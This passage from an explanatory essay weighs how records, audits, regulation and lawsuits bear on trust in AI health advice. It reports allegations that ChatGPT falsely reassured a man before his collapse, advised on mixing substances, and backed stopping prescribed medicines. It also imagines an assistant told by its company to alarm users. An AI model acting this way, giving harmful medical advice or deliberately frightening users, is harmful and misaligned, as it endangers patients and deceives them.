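Winters also alleges a failure of this kind. Hours before his collapse, he asked ChatGPT whether he should go to the hospital for tenderness in his groin, and it told him the feeling was probably not dangerous.

### What institutions can supply

A person who cannot check a claim may be able to rely on somebody who has checked the system. Records, audits, regulation and legal liability can help, mostly by making false statements rarer, but none of them can establish that a particular statement is true.

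A published accuracy record gives the error rate on past cases. For the woman, it could replace the invented 98% and 18% with measured figures, or show how well calibrated the assistant's forecasts are. It cannot show whether the answer she received is one of the errors, and it may not apply if the company has since changed the model or its instructions. A poor record can still be reason enough not to rely on a system. Tanatarova reports that Northwestern Medicine tested ten apps that look for skin cancer in photographs, and that none met the benchmarks for identifying worrying marks accurately. Anyone who knows this has good reason not to skip a doctor's visit because of such an app's result.

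Harm in ordinary use is harder to count than errors in a test. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) cites Binghamton University researchers, who point out that when a chatbot's health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel to report it.

An outside auditor can see things the woman cannot, including the company's instructions to the assistant. Suppose she thought there was a 20% chance that the company had told the assistant to alarm users, and an audit lowered that to 2%. After hearing "cancer", she would then put the chance of cancer at 68% instead of 55%. The assistant could still make honest mistakes. She would also need to know who paid the auditor, and whether the company could have changed the instructions after the audit.

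Regulators can require evidence before a company sells software for a medical purpose. In the United States and the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot may avoid the strictest rules if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis. If a product were approved, the woman would know that it had met a standard for a stated use, such as detecting spots on liver scans. The approval would not cover a forecast she got from it if nobody had assessed it for forecasting.

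Other rules concern how companies present advice and who is liable for mistakes. According to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, Winters relies partly on a new California provision that bars AI systems from suggesting that their health advice comes from licensed professionals. A chatbot could obey that rule and still give wrong health advice. Tanatarova describes a draft Utah bill that would require telling patients when certain AI systems are used in their care and would set out who is legally responsible for errors.

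Legal liability gives a company a reason to prevent harmful statements, and may compensate people afterwards. The reason is stronger when victims win more often. Suppose the company earns 50 units from each woman it falsely alarms, and one in 100 of them wins 2,000 units in damages. The company then pays an average of 20 units per woman, so false alarms remain profitable.

Liability is especially weak for forecasts, because the woman could not use her survival to prove in court that the 60% figure was wrong.

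### Where the lawsuits stand

The lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice have not yet established how far a company is liable for what its chatbot says. Wan's parents, Winters, and the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, all sued in San Francisco. Nelson's family alleges that he followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing substances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). David Rosenthal, a Washington man, alleges that ChatGPT advised him on medicines and supported his decision to stop one that his doctor had prescribed. He says this contributed to his involuntary admission to a mental health facility. According to CBS News, he also acknowledges in his complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

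*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the separate suits that eight US states filed on 14 October. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, and they list dangerous medical advice among the harms. That charge concerns what the company told the public, not whether the chatbot contradicted what it represents as true. The private plaintiffs do not need to prove that the chatbot lied either. Winters, for example, is suing for negligence and a defective product, and an honest error could be enough for both claims.

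OpenAI replied to Winters that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Under OpenAI's terms of service, people use the answers at their sole risk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told CBS that disclaimers can protect a company up to a point, but a chatbot's own statements may eventually contradict them. In Wan's case, OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said she had used an older model, since withdrawn.

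In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 earlier suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The suits concern GPT-4o, the model that Winters and Wan used. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported in late October that Wan's case was joining them, that her parents' allegations were unproven, and that OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. Tanatarova's account of 1 December still calls the medical claims allegations and mentions no ruling.

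### When the alternative is no advice

The plaintiffs want stricter limits. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI should have made advice on prescription medicines as firmly off-limits as reproducing copyrighted text. Winters wants ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, suspended until independent auditors certify that it is safe. OpenAI responds that blaming chatbots alone could keep people from tools that help them.

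Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use these tools. He told KIOS that because care is hard to afford and reach, advice from AI is often much better than no advice, or than advice from a second cousin. Patients who do get appointments may still not get the help they need. Winters says he saw several doctors from 2022 onwards and they largely dismissed his symptoms, so he looked for answers online.

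The woman's case shows when Wachter's argument holds. Suppose a biopsy costs her 5 units in fares, fees and lost wages, and before she hears from the assistant, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the spots are cancer. Her expected loss is then 6 if she continues treatment without a biopsy and 7 if she has one (5 for the biopsy and 2 for its possible errors), so she would skip it.

An assistant that gives its own reading can help her decide whether to pay for the biopsy. If she has the biopsy only when the assistant says "cancer", her expected loss falls to about 3.1, much lower than with no advice. If the assistant instead says "cancer" to everyone and she believes it, she always pays for the biopsy, and her expected loss is 7, slightly higher than with no advice.

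False reassurance can do more damage to someone who would otherwise have sought care. Wan had a neurologist, and Winters had a wife who was a nurse and wanted him to follow medical advice. If their allegations are true, the chatbot's advice replaced better advice that was available, so it should be compared with that advice rather than with no advice.

Making checks easier would help people on both sides of this argument. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that much of a model's reasoning takes too much work for one person to verify. They propose storing pieces of that reasoning with their evidence, their limits and a record of who has checked them, so that later users can build on earlier checks. A specialist's earlier check of how the assistant interprets the word "suspicious" could save the woman a fee, though her own scan would still be unchecked.

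If she can afford only one appointment, she can use the assistant to prepare for it. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor and AI researcher at Harvard Medical School, recommends using a language model just before or after seeing a doctor, but not to decide whether something is an emergency. She could bring the scan report and the assistant's reasons for saying "cancer", and ask the doctor whether a biopsy would change her treatment.
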